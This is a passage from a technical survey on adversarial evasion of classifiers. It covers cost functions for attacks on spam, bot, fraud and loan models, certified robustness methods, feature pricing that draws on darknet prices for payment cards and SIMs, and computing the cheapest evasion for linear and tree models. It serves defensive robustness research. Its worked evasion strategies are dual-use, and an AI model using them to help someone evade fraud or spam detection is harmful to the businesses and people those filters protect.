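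Attacks had a much lower cost under the equivalence-based cost function than under L1, and the gap widened as the classes grew. This is partly by construction, since giving some changes zero cost can only help the attacker. The effect on feature selection is more informative. Without an attacker, the filters' error was typically lowest with a moderate number of features, but with an attacker the best number tended to be higher under both cost functions. When the defender drops a feature, the attacker can use that word unobserved, and zero-cost swaps make such words easier to exploit. The 2018 paper also compares classes of words up to two, three and four letters apart on the Enron data, where test error rose with class size.

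These experiments tested misspellings, not synonyms, and the classes were crude. "Pills" and "bills" differ by one letter, but a spammer selling pills can't swap them freely, so the simulated attacker was probably too strong in this respect. The pattern may also be less general than the Enron results suggest. In comments that NeurIPS published with the 2014 paper, a reviewer asked why error did not show the same downward trend on the Ling-spam and advertisement data.

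As a simple defence, Li and Vorobeychik merged each class into a single feature, which records whether any member is present or adds up the members' counts. A swap within the class then leaves the feature vector unchanged. On the Enron data, the defence often beat two existing methods designed for adversarial settings. It did relatively poorly on Ling-spam, where an ordinary support vector machine already had a fairly low error rate.

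### Certificates stated in edit distance

Many current text classifiers depend on word order, so L1 distance on word counts can't describe their robustness. Researchers have instead developed robustness certificates based on edit distance. A certificate of radius r guarantees that no sequence of up to r edits changes the classifier's decision on a given input.

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, produced such certificates for malware detectors that read a program as a sequence of bytes. They argue that edit distance is a reasonable proxy for the attacker's cost, because many attacks repeat small edits and the distance grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds.

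Their method deletes each byte at random with probability $p_{\text{del}}$, classifies what remains, repeats this many times and takes a vote. Although it only ever deletes, it protects against insertions and substitutions too. Suppose an attacker substitutes r bytes. With probability $p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$, the random deletions remove all r of them, and what remains could equally have come from the original file. The attacker can influence the vote only in the other cases, so the winning side's share μ falls by at most $1-p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$. With two classes and a simple majority, the decision holds if

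$$\mu-1+p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}\;\ge\;\tfrac12$$

The proof for general edits uses the longest common subsequence of the two files in the same way. In practice, the researchers estimate μ from a sample of votes, so each certificate holds only with high probability.

This inequality limits the radius even when the vote is unanimous. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, the largest possible radius is 138 bytes. On one malware dataset, the median certified radius at that rate was 137 bytes, so the deletion rate, not the classifier's confidence, was the main constraint. Accuracy on unaltered files was 96.5%, compared with 98.9% without the defence. Raising the rate to 99.9% increased the median radius to 688 bytes but reduced accuracy to 83.7%.

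A radius of 137 bytes was only about 0.06% of a typical file in that dataset, but small edits can be enough to evade detection. When Huang and colleagues ran a widely used set of hand-written detection rules on a second dataset, fewer than 128 bytes triggered 83% of the matches, so an attacker could evade most of those rules with a change of that size.

*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) applies random deletion to whole words and extends it to more than two classes. Earlier certificates for text often covered only substitutions, so a single inserted word invalidated them. On a spam dataset with emails averaging 228 words, a classifier given about a tenth of the words in each vote was 97.81% accurate, compared with 98.02% for an ordinary one. The median certified radius was six words, which is again the most that a 90% deletion rate allows. On film reviews, the same deletion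 rate gave a median radius of two words and lowered accuracy from 93.47% to 88.26%.

Six words is a modest budget for a spammer. The one in Dalvi and colleagues' first experiment could afford about 20 added words.

In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) made the deletion rate depend on text length, because long texts can lose a larger share of their words and still be classifiable. They report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude over the best previous method. But the number of texts covered grows quickly with the radius. In the 2024 spam results, a radius of six words covered at least $10^{38}$ texts, or more than six orders of magnitude per word. At that rate, an increase of 30 orders of magnitude corresponds to a radius roughly five words larger.

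Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, certify against character edits without random sampling. They calculate an upper limit G on how much one edit can change the gap between the scores of the predicted class and a rival class. If the gap is g, no rival can score higher than the predicted class within g/G edits, rounded down. They keep G small by rescaling each layer of the network during training. The L1 proof above also limits the effect of a single edit.

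The guarantees come with a considerable loss of accuracy. On a news classification dataset, the best classifier labelled 74.8% of unaltered texts correctly. The method certified correct labels for 38.8% of texts against one character edit and 13.9% against two. Checking every possible single edit showed that 62.1% of texts actually kept their correct label, so the looseness of the limit G accounted for much of the shortfall. Exhaustive checking is slow because one text can have up to 85,686 variants one edit away, and it becomes impractical at two edits.

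Changing "cheap" to "ch3ap" is one character edit and changing "now" to "today" is four, so the earlier example lies well outside a two-edit certificate. The method also doesn't cover transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. One obstacle is that these models group characters into larger units before processing them, and changing one character can alter the grouping.

Like L1, edit distance doesn't measure meaning. In an example from Huang and colleagues' 2023 paper, "He likes cat" is one substitution away from both "He loves cat" and "He hates cat". A sentiment classifier with a certificate of radius one must give all three the same label, so it gets at least one wrong. The problem is less serious for spam, where changing one word rarely makes an advertisement legitimate.

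### When L1 on counts is enough

Reordering makes L1 a poor measure of the distance between two particular emails, but it doesn't affect the minimal adversarial cost for a filter that depends only on word counts. The spammer can reach any word counts that pass the filter using exactly as many insertions and deletions as the L1 distance to those counts, and can leave the surviving words in their original order because rearranging them would not help. The fewest insertions and deletions needed to evade the filter therefore equals the lowest L1 distance to any count vector that passes.

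The search has to use whole, non-negative counts. If an email contains "free" five times and the filter passes it when that count is 2.5 or lower, a search over fractions finds an L1 cost of 2.5, but the spammer must delete three copies.

This result also holds when the filter's features are presence indicators, normalised frequencies or word-level TF-IDF values, because all of these can be calculated from raw counts. A defender can search over counts, convert each candidate into the filter's features to see whether it passes, and measure the cost on the counts. This avoids the distortions described above, provided the counts include any words outside the filter's vocabulary that affect the features, for example by adding to the email's length.

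If a substitution counts as one edit, a minimum L1 cost of m means that the spammer needs between m/2 and m edits. However, the attack with the lowest L1 cost may not be the one with the fewest edits. Suppose a spammer can evade the filter either by deleting three words or by replacing two. The deletions have the lower L1 cost, at 3 against 4, but the replacements have the lower Levenshtein distance, at 2 against 3. To find the attack with the fewest edits, the defender should minimise the bag distance directly. If some replacements fully preserve the message, the defender can add up the counts within each group of equivalent words and apply L1 to the totals, so that swapping equivalent words has no cost.

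L1 distance on word counts gives no guarantee for a classifier that depends on word order, because two emails with identical counts can receive different labels.

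## Setting the weight of each feature

In a weighted L1 cost, Lowd and Meek interpret the weight $c_i$ of feature i as the cost of changing that feature by one unit. Changing feature i by one unit therefore costs as much as changing feature j by $c_i/c_j$ units. If the product's name has a weight of 8 and each ordinary word has a weight of 1, a spammer would rather delete seven ordinary words than the name, but would be indifferent between deleting eight ordinary words and deleting the name. Lowd and Meek give the product's name as an example of a costly feature, and Nelson and colleagues add the payload URL, the link the email is meant to deliver.

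Multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change which attack has the lowest cost, so a defender who only wants to find that attack needs only the ratios between weights. To work out whether the attack is worthwhile for the attacker, the defender needs weights in the same units as the attacker's gain, usually money.

### Infinite and zero weights

When a feature has an infinite weight, every input with a finite cost has the same value for that feature as the base instance, and Nelson and colleagues' search algorithms do not change it. If a filter flags every email containing the payload URL, and the URL has an infinite weight, the minimal adversarial cost is infinite.

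That result holds only if the spammer cannot change the URL. If the spammer can register a new web address for $10 and redirect it to the same shop, the URL's weight should be $10.

Lowd and Meek exclude zero weights, and Nelson and colleagues show that a zero weight makes the cost ball unbounded in that feature's direction. This happens, for example, if invisible padding at the end of an email has zero weight.

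Suppose the spammer has found a passing email at a cost of 3. If the filter also passes the original email once it has a million characters of padding, which add no cost, the minimal adversarial cost is 0, and 3 is not within any constant factor of 0. If padding never helps, the spammer can't establish that with queries, because a longer padding than any tried might still work. With several zero-weight features, the spammer would also have to search every combination of them. An attacker who finds a zero-cost evasion has found an optimal one, but in general no search can guarantee finding even a near-optimal evasion.

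Nelson and colleagues suggest giving each free feature a small positive weight and halving it on each new run, so the search reaches further along those features each time. This may find a free evasion, but if it doesn't, the attacker eventually has to stop without knowing whether one exists.

The problem is milder when the free features have limited ranges. If a spammer doesn't care what time an email goes out, for example, they have only the 24 hours of the day to try. A minimal adversarial cost of zero is also useful to a defender, since it means the attacker can get past the filter by changing only free features.

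### Two ways to change a weight by accident

A weight is a cost per unit of change, so it has to change when the unit does. If altering a transaction amount costs a fraudster 2 cents per dollar, the weight is 0.02 and a $100 change costs $2. If a programmer then stores amounts in cents but leaves the weight at 0.02, the same change becomes 10,000 units and appears to cost $200. In the general formula, multiplying a feature's values by $s$ requires dividing its weight by $s^p$ to keep the cost the same.

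Standardising the data has the same effect. Many classifiers work better when the programmer divides each feature by its standard deviation, but setting every weight to one afterwards still fixes the relative costs of the features. If account age has a standard deviation of 500 days and likes per tweet has a standard deviation of 2, equal weights under L1 make one extra like per tweet as costly as 250 days of age. To keep the original costs, the defender has to multiply each weight by the feature's standard deviation raised to the power p.

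Changing p can also change the effect of the weights. In the formula $\left(\sum_d c_d|x_d-x_d^A|^p\right)^{1/p}$, the weight is inside the root but is not raised to the power p, so changing feature d alone by one unit has a cost of $c_d^{1/p}$. The table compares this cost, for a weight of 100, with the cost under a formula that multiplies the change by its weight before raising it to the power p.

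| Exponent | Weight outside the power | Weight inside the power |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1/2 | 10,000 | 100 |
| p = 1 | 100 | 100 |
| p = 2 | 10 | 100 |
| p = 4 | 3.16 | 100 |
| Limit as p grows (L∞) | 1 | 100 |

A defender who sets weights under L1 and then switches to L2 has therefore cut a hundredfold price difference to a tenfold one. Putting the weight inside the power avoids this:

$$A(x)=\left(\sum_{d} \big(c_d\,|x_d-x_d^A|\big)^p\right)^{1/p}\;\longrightarrow\;\max_d\, c_d\,|x_d-x_d^A| \quad\text{as } p\to\infty$$

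The two formulas are the same at p = 1. For any other finite p, replacing $c_d$ with $c_d^{\,p}$ in the first formula gives the second.

Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) use the weighted maximum in *CaFA* to test classifiers of tabular data. The weight of each numerical feature is one divided by its range, so a budget of 1/30 lets a feature that runs from 0 to 90 change by up to 3. Because the maximum does not depend on how many features change, they then try to reduce that number. They repeatedly freeze the feature that contributes least to the attack and run the attack again, until it stops improving or reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

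### Market prices and working time

When attackers buy what they need, the defender can look up the prices. Kireev and colleagues priced the features in three datasets as follows.

| Dataset | Feature | Price of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter bots | Likes per tweet, retweets per tweet | $0.025 |
| | Tweets, replies | $2 |
| Card fraud | Device type | $0.10 |
| | Email domain | $0.20 |
| | Payment card type | $20 |
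| Home loans | Minor details, such as the weekday or hour of the application | $0.10 |
| | Declared income | $1 per extra $1 |
| | Phone details | $10 |
| | Car or property ownership, housing, occupation, address mismatches | $100 |
| | Education, family status, children | $1,000 |
| | Outside credit score | $10,000 per step |

Some of these prices are better supported than others. The Twitter, payment card and phone prices come from darknet markets, where the researchers found payment cards for about $20 and SIM cards for $10. They describe the $1,000 and $10,000 figures as examples, and they include the income price to show that the method can handle numerical features.

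The cost of a change should be that of the cheapest way to produce the new value. Buying a different phone might cost hundreds of dollars, but software can make one device look like another, so Kireev and colleagues set the cost of this change at 10 cents.

When a feature is an average, the cost of raising it by one unit depends on how many items are averaged. On an account with 200 tweets, raising the average by one like per tweet takes 200 likes, or $5 if a like costs 2.5 cents. The table has a single price for all accounts, regardless of how many tweets they have.

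For credit scores, Kireev and colleagues modelled "piggybacking", in which an applicant pays someone with good credit to share an account. They assumed that each arrangement moves the applicant's score halfway to the maximum of 1. Raising a score from x to x' then costs

$$\$10{,}000\times\log_2\frac{1-x}{1-x'}$$

Raising the score from 0.5 to 0.75 takes one arrangement, and so does raising it from 0.9 to 0.95. A fixed weight on the score can't give both changes the same cost. If the defender set the weight from the first change, at $40,000 per point, the second would appear to cost $2,000 instead of $10,000. But the cost is linear in $\log_2(1-x)$, so the defender can replace the score with that quantity and give it a weight of $10,000. Kireev and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is only a rough guess at how the agencies calculate scores.

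Rough prices may be good enough when the gain is large. For example, 25 loan features have fixed prices, ranging from $0.10 to $1,000, and changing all of them costs $4,340.50. That is about 1% of the average profit from a successful attack on an undefended loan classifier, which is $400,000 to $600,000. Doubling those prices would hardly affect whether an attack is profitable, but changing their ratios could affect which attack costs least.

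If an attacker does the work themselves, the defender can estimate its cost by multiplying the time it takes by a wage. Kireev and colleagues assign a higher cost to a new email domain than to a new device type because registering an address usually takes manual work. The defender has to divide one-off costs by the number of times the attacker will use the result. A $500 script for misspelling words adds $50 to the cost of each email if the spammer sends ten, but a twentieth of a cent if they send a million.

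### Lost sales and expert judgement

Lowd and Meek's spammer loses sales by changing an email, and those losses don't have a market price. A spammer could measure them by sending different versions of the email. Suppose a million copies of the original bring in 50 orders, each worth $20 in profit. The same number without the product's name bring in 10 orders, a loss of $800, and without the word "amazing" they bring in 49, a loss of $20. The product's name would then get 40 times the weight of "amazing". The larger loss is clear, but a difference of one order could easily be chance, so measuring the smaller weight would take a much bigger trial.

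A defender rarely has such figures and may have to ask people who know the trade. Questions about exchange rates are easier to answer than questions about absolute weights. The defender could ask, for example, how many ordinary words a spammer would give up to keep the product's name. Comparing every other feature with one reference feature takes D − 1 questions, and the defender can use extra questions to check that the answers are consistent.

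Suppose an expert says that the name is worth 5 adjectives, an adjective is worth 4 filler words, and the name is worth 10 filler words. The first two answers imply that the name is worth 20 filler words, which contradicts the third. One way to reconcile them is to choose weights whose ratios are as close as possible to the answers on a logarithmic scale. That makes the name worth about 4 adjectives, an adjective worth about 3.2 filler words, and the name worth about 12.6 filler words. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, it's more practical to compare a few groups of words than individual ones.

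### Learning weights from past attacks

The changes that attackers chose in the past also say something about their costs. Suppose a linear filter adds 3 points to an email's spam score for each "free" and 2 for each "pills". A spammer who knows this gets an email through by deleting only copies of "free", although there were enough copies of "pills" to do the same job. Under L1, removing a point through "free" must have cost no more than removing one through "pills":

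$$\frac{c_{\text{free}}}{3}\le\frac{c_{\text{pills}}}{2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad c_{\text{free}}\le 1.5\,c_{\text{pills}}$$

The attack gives an inequality rather than a weight. More attacks of the same kind on the same filter give the same inequality, but a filter with different scores could give a new one.

The inequality also depends on what the spammer believed. If they wrongly thought that "free" was worth 10 points, their choice shows only that $c_{\text{free}}$ is at most 5 times $c_{\text{pills}}$. Choi, Ma and Alfeld (2026) proved a general result of this kind in *SHERLOC*. They describe an attacker by what the attacker believes about the classifier, which changes the attacker can make, and what the attacker wants. They show that, given a linear classifier, any observed attack and any two of these, some choice of the third makes the attack optimal. An attacker who often changes a feature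 may therefore do so because its weight in the cost function is low, or because they think the classifier relies on it.

Choi and colleagues' method searches for an attacker whose best attacks would match the observed ones. Their simulated attackers had a quadratic limit on changes, with a coefficient for each feature and each pair of features. The researchers scored the limits the method recovered on a scale where 1 meant as good as knowing the true limit, 0 meant no better than the starting guess, and negative scores meant worse than that guess.

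| Features (synthetic data) | Linear classifier | Quadratic classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.17 | not tested |
| 12 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.07 | 0.99 |

The scores for linear classifiers are low even though the researchers supplied the relative lengths of the cost ball's axes, so only the axes' directions had to be inferred. In every case, the inferred attacker still reproduced the observed attacks almost perfectly. Quadratic classifiers gave better results because the best attack on them varies with the input, so each observed attack adds information.

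Real data was much harder. The scores for linear classifiers were strongly negative. For quadratic classifiers, they were between 0.19 and 0.49 on handwritten digits and −4.4 on breast cancer records.

Choi and colleagues also report that defences built on inferred attackers achieved about 90–100% of the improvement possible with full knowledge of the attacker, mainly in tests where they inferred the attacker's beliefs. In the tests where they inferred the limits on changes, even knowing the true limits improved the defence too little for a meaningful comparison. The experiments therefore don't show that learned weights are good enough to defend with.

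### Spread and importance

Many researchers calculate weights from the dataset instead, which needs no knowledge of attackers. Ben-Tov and colleagues, for example, use each feature's range as an automatic stand-in for effort, which puts dollars and days on a common scale. This assumes that moving across the full range is equally hard for every feature. If the range comes from the data, a single extreme record can change the weight. One account ten times older than any other would make account age appear about a tenth as hard to change.

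A related method takes correlations into account. In strategic classification, which studies people who alter their features to get a favourable decision, *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) describes the Mahalanobis distance as the usual cost. In its standard form, this distance divides by the spread of the data in every direction, so a change that follows the usual pattern costs less than one that goes against it. *Strategic Feature Selection* (2026) uses a more general quadratic cost, $\tfrac12 a^\top H a$, where a is the change and H is a matrix of weights. The diagonal entries of H price each feature, and the others price pairs of features. For example, take

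$$H=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The cost is 1 for raising either feature, or both, by one unit, and 3 for raising one and lowering the other. This could describe declared income and declared tax, which look consistent when they move together. A plain Lp cost can't link them in this way. The disadvantage is that H has many weights to set, with 406 separate entries for 28 features.

A defender can fill in the matrix from correlations in the data, but the result measures how unusual a change is, not what it costs. For example, income and tax may rise together in honest records, while a forger has to pay separately for each document. *When Tabular Foundation Models Meet Strategic Tabular Data* (2026) tests its method with Mahalanobis costs, Euclidean costs, which ignore correlations, and costs that vary from person to person.

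Some attacks on tabular data weight features by importance. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) describes one, LowProFool, which concentrates its changes on features that domain experts consider less important. Kireev and colleagues say the same approach measures importance by a feature's correlation with the correct label. In both descriptions, the attack aims to avoid notice. A loan officer may look closely at income and ignore the hour of the application, but the officer's attention doesn't indicate the cost of changing either one.

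Importance weights can also hide a classifier's weaknesses. If device type predicts fraud well, it gets a heavy weight, and a simulated fraudster avoids changing it even though a real one could change it for 10 cents. In the extreme case, the defender makes each weight proportional to the size of a linear classifier's coefficient for that feature. Every feature then lowers the score by the same amount per unit of cost, so none looks like a weak point.

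Attacks in this research still rarely use financial costs. Of the nine earlier attacks on tabular data that Ben-Tov and colleagues compare, four count the changed features, two use L2 or L∞, two use importance, and only Kireev and colleagues' attack uses financial costs. Ben-Tov and colleagues object to financial costs because someone has to set them by hand for each new application.

### Raising, lowering and switching

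Raising a feature may cost more than lowering it. A bot operator has to buy extra likes, for instance, but can get rid of them by deleting popular tweets. Kireev and colleagues therefore use two weights for each numerical feature, one for increases and one for decreases:

$$c_d^{+}\max(x_d-x_d^A,\,0)\;+\;c_d^{-}\max(x_d^A-x_d,\,0)$$

Separate weights for increases and decreases make the L1 cost ball lopsided. Its corners on the axis of feature d are $C/c_d^{+}$ above the base instance and $C/c_d^{-}$ below it. The cost is no longer a norm, because reversing a change can alter its cost, but the ball is still convex and the triangle inequality still holds. The two weights can also express one-way restrictions. For example, Dalvi and colleagues' spammer, who could add words but not delete them, has a weight of 1 for increases and an infinite weight for decreases.

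Both weights can depend on the base instance, which solves the problem with average likes. If an account has 200 tweets and a like costs 2.5 cents, raising its average by one like takes 200 likes, so the weight is $5. However, if a change is made in two stages and the defender recalculates the weights after the first, the total cost can differ from that of making the same change at once.

Kireev and colleagues give each one-hot entry of a categorical feature half the price of switching the category, because a switch changes two entries. The factor of one half is specific to L1. Under L2, where the weight multiplies the squared change, a switch between two entries of weight $c$ costs $\sqrt{2c}$, so a $20 switch needs a weight of 200 on each entry. Under the weighted maximum, each entry needs the full $20, because only the larger of the two weighted changes counts.

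Kireev and colleagues use the price of the cheapest switch, which can be a crude approximation when prices differ. If a fraudster can switch to a prepaid card for $5 or a credit card for $50, both switches appear to cost $5. To use exact prices, a defender can give the entry for the original value a weight of zero and the entry for each alternative a weight equal to its full price. But a search that treats the entries as ordinary numbers could then set the original entry to zero for free and leave the transaction with no card type, so the search must require the entries to add up to one.

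### Why a lower bound is enough

Kireev and colleagues' advice to use a lower bound on the attacker's costs works because the estimated cost ball then contains every change the attacker can afford. The same reasoning shows when the defender can stop refining the weights. If the true L1 weights are between one and three times the estimates, the true minimal adversarial cost is also between one and three times the estimated one. An estimate of $30 then means a true cost between $30 and $90. If a successful attack is worth $25, it doesn't pay, and the weights are precise enough. If it's worth $50, whether it pays depends on where the true cost falls in that range.

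The bound has to hold for every feature, not just on average. Suppose a defender estimates that two features cost $10 each to change, when the true prices are $15 and $5. The average is right, but an attacker who needs to change only the second feature pays half the estimated cost. When a defender faces several kinds of attacker, the safe weight for each feature is the lowest price any of them pays, even if no single attacker gets all the low prices.

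Even if the cost of each feature is a correct lower bound, the total can be too high when one action changes several features. Six of Kireev and colleagues' loan features record whether the applicant's registered, home and work addresses are in different regions or cities. Changing any one of these features costs $100. Moving the registered address could change four of them at once, giving a total of $400 for a single action. The defender can avoid this by assigning a cost to the action and counting it once, however many features it changes.

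Lower bounds can also go out of date. The $20 payment card and $10 SIM card were market prices when Kireev and colleagues wrote their paper, and if either price fell, the estimate based on it would be too high to serve as a lower bound.

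## Computing the cheapest change when the classifier is known

Someone who knows exactly how a classifier scores its inputs can compute the minimal adversarial cost without querying the classifier. The problem ranges from one line of arithmetic to NP-hard, depending on the classifier, on p, and on whether features can change by any amount or only in fixed steps.

### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a coefficient $w_d$, adds up the results, and flags the input if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose the base instance scores $m$ points above the threshold. Lowd and Meek call this excess the gap. To avoid being flagged, the attacker must lower the score by $m$. Assume for now that every feature can move by any amount in either direction.

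Under L1, changing feature d by one unit costs $c_d$ and lowers the score by up to $|w_d|$, or $|w_d|/c_d$ per unit of cost. Lowd and Meek point out that the attacker need only change the feature with the highest ratio, because no other feature gives the same drop at a lower cost. The minimal cost of lowering the score by m is m divided by that ratio.

Under L2, the attacker does better by spreading the change. If feature d changes by $v_d$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

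$$\sum_d |w_d||v_d| \;=\; \sum_d \frac{|w_d|}{\sqrt{c_d}}\cdot\sqrt{c_d}\,|v_d| \;\le\; \sqrt{\sum_d \frac{w_d^2}{c_d}}\;\cdot\;\sqrt{\sum_d c_d v_d^2}$$

The left side is the largest drop in score that changes of these sizes can produce, and the last factor is their L2 cost. Each unit of cost therefore lowers the score by at most $\sqrt{\sum_d w_d^2/c_d}$. The attacker achieves this maximum by changing each feature in proportion to $w_d/c_d$.

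For the weighted maximum, a budget of $C$ lets each feature move by up to $C/c_d$, independently of the others. The attacker moves every feature to its limit, which lowers the score by $C\sum_d |w_d|/c_d$.

In each case, the number of points that one unit of cost can buy is the dual norm of the coefficients, and the minimal adversarial cost is

$$\frac{m}{\text{dual norm}}$$

| Cost function | Dual norm | Cheapest change |
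|---|---|---|
| L1 | $\max_d \lvert w_d\rvert/c_d$ | The feature with the highest ratio |
| L2 | $\sqrt{\sum_d w_d^2/c_d}$ | Every feature, in proportion to $w_d/c_d$ |
| L∞ (weighted maximum) | $\sum_d \lvert w_d\rvert/c_d$ | Every feature, by an amount proportional to $1/c_d$ |

*Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) has a short proof for norms in general: a budget of ε lowers a linear score by at most ε times the dual norm, and some change achieves this. For unweighted costs, *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) also gives the cheapest change for every p of at least 1, a result it credits to Melachrinoudis. With weights and p above 1, the same argument makes the change to feature d proportional to

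$$\left(\frac{|w_d|}{c_d}\right)^{1/(p-1)}$$

As p falls towards 1, the exponent grows without limit and almost all of the change goes to the feature with the best ratio. As p rises, the exponent approaches zero and the changes to different features become closer in size. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, show the same pattern in attacks on an image classifier. The attacks altered a few pixels when p was near 1 and nearly all of them when p was large.

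For p below 1, the cost ball extends furthest along the axes, so the cheapest attack again changes a single feature. Under unweighted L0, the cost is 1, because a large enough change to any feature with a non-zero coefficient is sufficient.

### An example with four words

Suppose a spam filter adds 4 points for each occurrence of the product's name, 2 for "free", 2 for "offer" and 1 for "now", so w = (4, 2, 2, 1). The spammer's email is 6 points over the threshold. For now, we allow word counts to be fractional or negative.

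When every cost weight is one, the dual norms are 4 for L1, 5 for L2 and 9 for L∞, which gives minimal costs of 1.5, 1.2 and 0.667. The table shows the cheapest reduction under each p and its cost under the other two.

| Reduction in the four counts | L1 cost | L2 cost | L∞ cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 0, 0, 0), cheapest under L1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| (0.96, 0.48, 0.48, 0.24), cheapest under L2 | 2.16 | 1.2 | 0.96 |
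| (0.67, 0.67, 0.67, 0.67), cheapest under L∞ | 2.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 |

A defender who searches for the cheapest L2 attack and then reports its L1 cost would get 2.16, which is 44% too high. The search has to minimise the cost function the defender wants to report.

Now give the product's name a weight of 8 and keep the other weights at one, so c = (8, 1, 1, 1).

| Cost function | Dual norm | Minimal cost | Cheapest reduction |
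|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 2 | 3 | 3 from "free" or "offer", or split between them |
| L2 | $\sqrt{11}$ ≈ 3.32 | 1.81 | (0.27, 1.09, 1.09, 0.55) |
| L∞ (weighted maximum) | 5.5 | 1.09 | (0.14, 1.09, 1.09, 1.09) |

Under L1, the spammer now leaves the product's name alone, because a unit of cost changes the score by only half a point there, compared with two points for "free". This holds for any weight above 2, so a defender who is unsure whether the right weight is 8 or 80 gets the same answer. Under L2 and L∞, the spammer still trims the name a little, so its exact weight has some effect. Even an infinite weight on the name would raise the L1, L2 and L∞ costs only to 3, 2 and 1.2.

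### How the cost changes with the number of features

Suppose a classifier has D features, each with coefficient a and cost weight 1. For any p of at least 1, the minimal Lp cost is $m/(a\,D^{1-1/p})$, which gives m/a under L1, $m/(a\sqrt{D})$ under L2 and $m/(aD)$ under L∞. With m = 6 and a = 1, the costs are as follows.

| Features | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
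| 10,000 | 6 | 0.06 | 0.0006 |

Extra features don't help an attacker under L1 because each one changes the score by the same amount per unit of change as the features already available. L∞ counts only the largest change, so the attacker can change every extra feature by up to that amount without increasing the L∞ norm. This is why changing each pixel by well under 1% can add up to a large change in an image classifier's score.

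The table keeps m fixed as D grows. If m grew in proportion to D, the L∞ cost would stay constant and the L1 cost would grow with D, but the ratios between the columns would not change.

Knowing the coefficients also becomes more useful as D grows. Franceschi and colleagues compared the cheapest change with random noise drawn from an Lp ball. For a linear classifier with randomly chosen coefficients and any p above 1, the noise had to be about $\sqrt{D}$ times as large as the cheapest change to have a given small chance of changing the decision. With 10,000 features, that is about 100 times as large, up to a constant factor.

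Coefficients are rarely equal in practice, and one large coefficient is enough to make the L1 cost low. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, compared two linear classifiers of handwritten digits, each with a 1.5% error rate. The one whose training had concentrated large coefficients on a few pixels was much easier to evade.

### When each word can go only once

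The calculations so far assume the spammer can remove 3 copies of "free" from an email that may contain only one. Suppose instead that the email contains each of the four words exactly once. The spammer can then only delete or keep each word, and must still lower the email's score by 6 points.

Deleting the three ordinary words removes only 5 points, so the spammer has to delete the product's name. With the weights (8, 1, 1, 1), the cheapest successful choice is to delete the name and either "free" or "offer", which removes exactly 6 points at a cost of 9, compared with 3 in the unlimited case.

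Choosing words by their ratio of points to cost no longer works. The spammer would delete "free", "offer" and "now", find the email still 1 point over the threshold, and then delete the product's name, for a total cost of 11. A second pass that restores any word that didn't need to be deleted lowers the cost to 9 here, but it can fail on larger problems.

This is a knapsack problem, which is NP-hard in general, like Dalvi and colleagues' camouflage problem. The four words are worth 9 points in total, so the spammer can keep words worth at most 3 points and wants those with the greatest total weight. The best choice is "now" and one of the two-point words. Dynamic programming is still fast when the scores are small whole numbers, because its table has about as many entries as the number of words times the number of points.

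The linear problem is hard only when the weights are unequal. If they are all equal, the spammer can delete words in order of their scores until the email passes, which here means two words.

For yes-or-no features, Kantchelian and colleagues note that the unweighted L1 and L2 problems both reduce to L0, while the L∞ cost of any successful attack is 1 and therefore not useful. With weights, the lowest-cost set of changes is the same under L1 and L2, because the L2 cost (3 in the example) is the square root of the L1 cost. The weighted maximum in the example is 8, the largest weight among the deleted words.

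Even telling whether a yes-or-no feature can change the decision can be hard. Lowd and Meek consider a linear classifier whose threshold and coefficients are whole numbers, except for one feature with a coefficient between 0 and 1. That feature can change the decision only if some set of the other coefficients adds up to exactly the threshold. Deciding whether such a set exists is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete.

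### Upper bounds and certified lower bounds

When the minimal adversarial cost takes too long to compute exactly, a defender can look for bounds on it. The cost of any passing input is an upper bound, since the minimum can be no higher. In the example, choosing words by ratio gives an upper bound of 11.

A lower bound requires a proof that no cheaper input evades the classifier. One way to prove this is to make the attacker's problem easier and solve the easier version exactly. Suppose the spammer could delete fractions of a word, up to one whole copy. The cheapest attack would then delete a quarter of the product's name at a cost of 2 and the three ordinary words at a cost of 3, for a total of 5. Every real attack is also allowed in the easier problem, so no real attack costs less than 5. The true minimum of 9 lies between the two bounds.

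An upper bound can show that a classifier is weak, but only a lower bound can show that it is strong. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*, stress that a failed attack doesn't prove that no attack exists. For example, a spammer who has a budget of 10 and chooses words by ratio runs out of money after deleting the three ordinary words, although a successful attack costs 9.

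Researchers often fix a budget and report the share of test inputs that a classifier still labels correctly. This figure can be too high if it comes from attacks, because a better attack might succeed on more inputs, and too low if it comes from certificates, because the method may be unable to prove that some safe inputs are safe.

### Tree ensembles

A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the account is less than 90 days old, and ends at a leaf that holds a score. A tree ensemble adds up the scores of many trees. This total changes only in jumps, so slightly altering a feature usually has no effect, and an attacker has no gradient to follow.

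Kantchelian and colleagues proved that finding any passing input for a tree ensemble can be NP-complete, even ignoring cost. They did this by a reduction from 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list is satisfied. Each clause becomes a tree that scores 1 if the chosen values satisfy it, and minus the number of clauses if they don't. The total is positive only if every clause is satisfied.

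Trained ensembles are often easier than this worst case. Kantchelian and colleagues found the cheapest attacks on them by solving a mixed-integer linear program, a type of optimisation problem with good general solvers. The program has a yes-or-no variable for every question in the trees and a variable for every leaf. Its constraints make the answers consistent (a value below 3 is also below 5), select one leaf per tree, and require the total score to cross the threshold.

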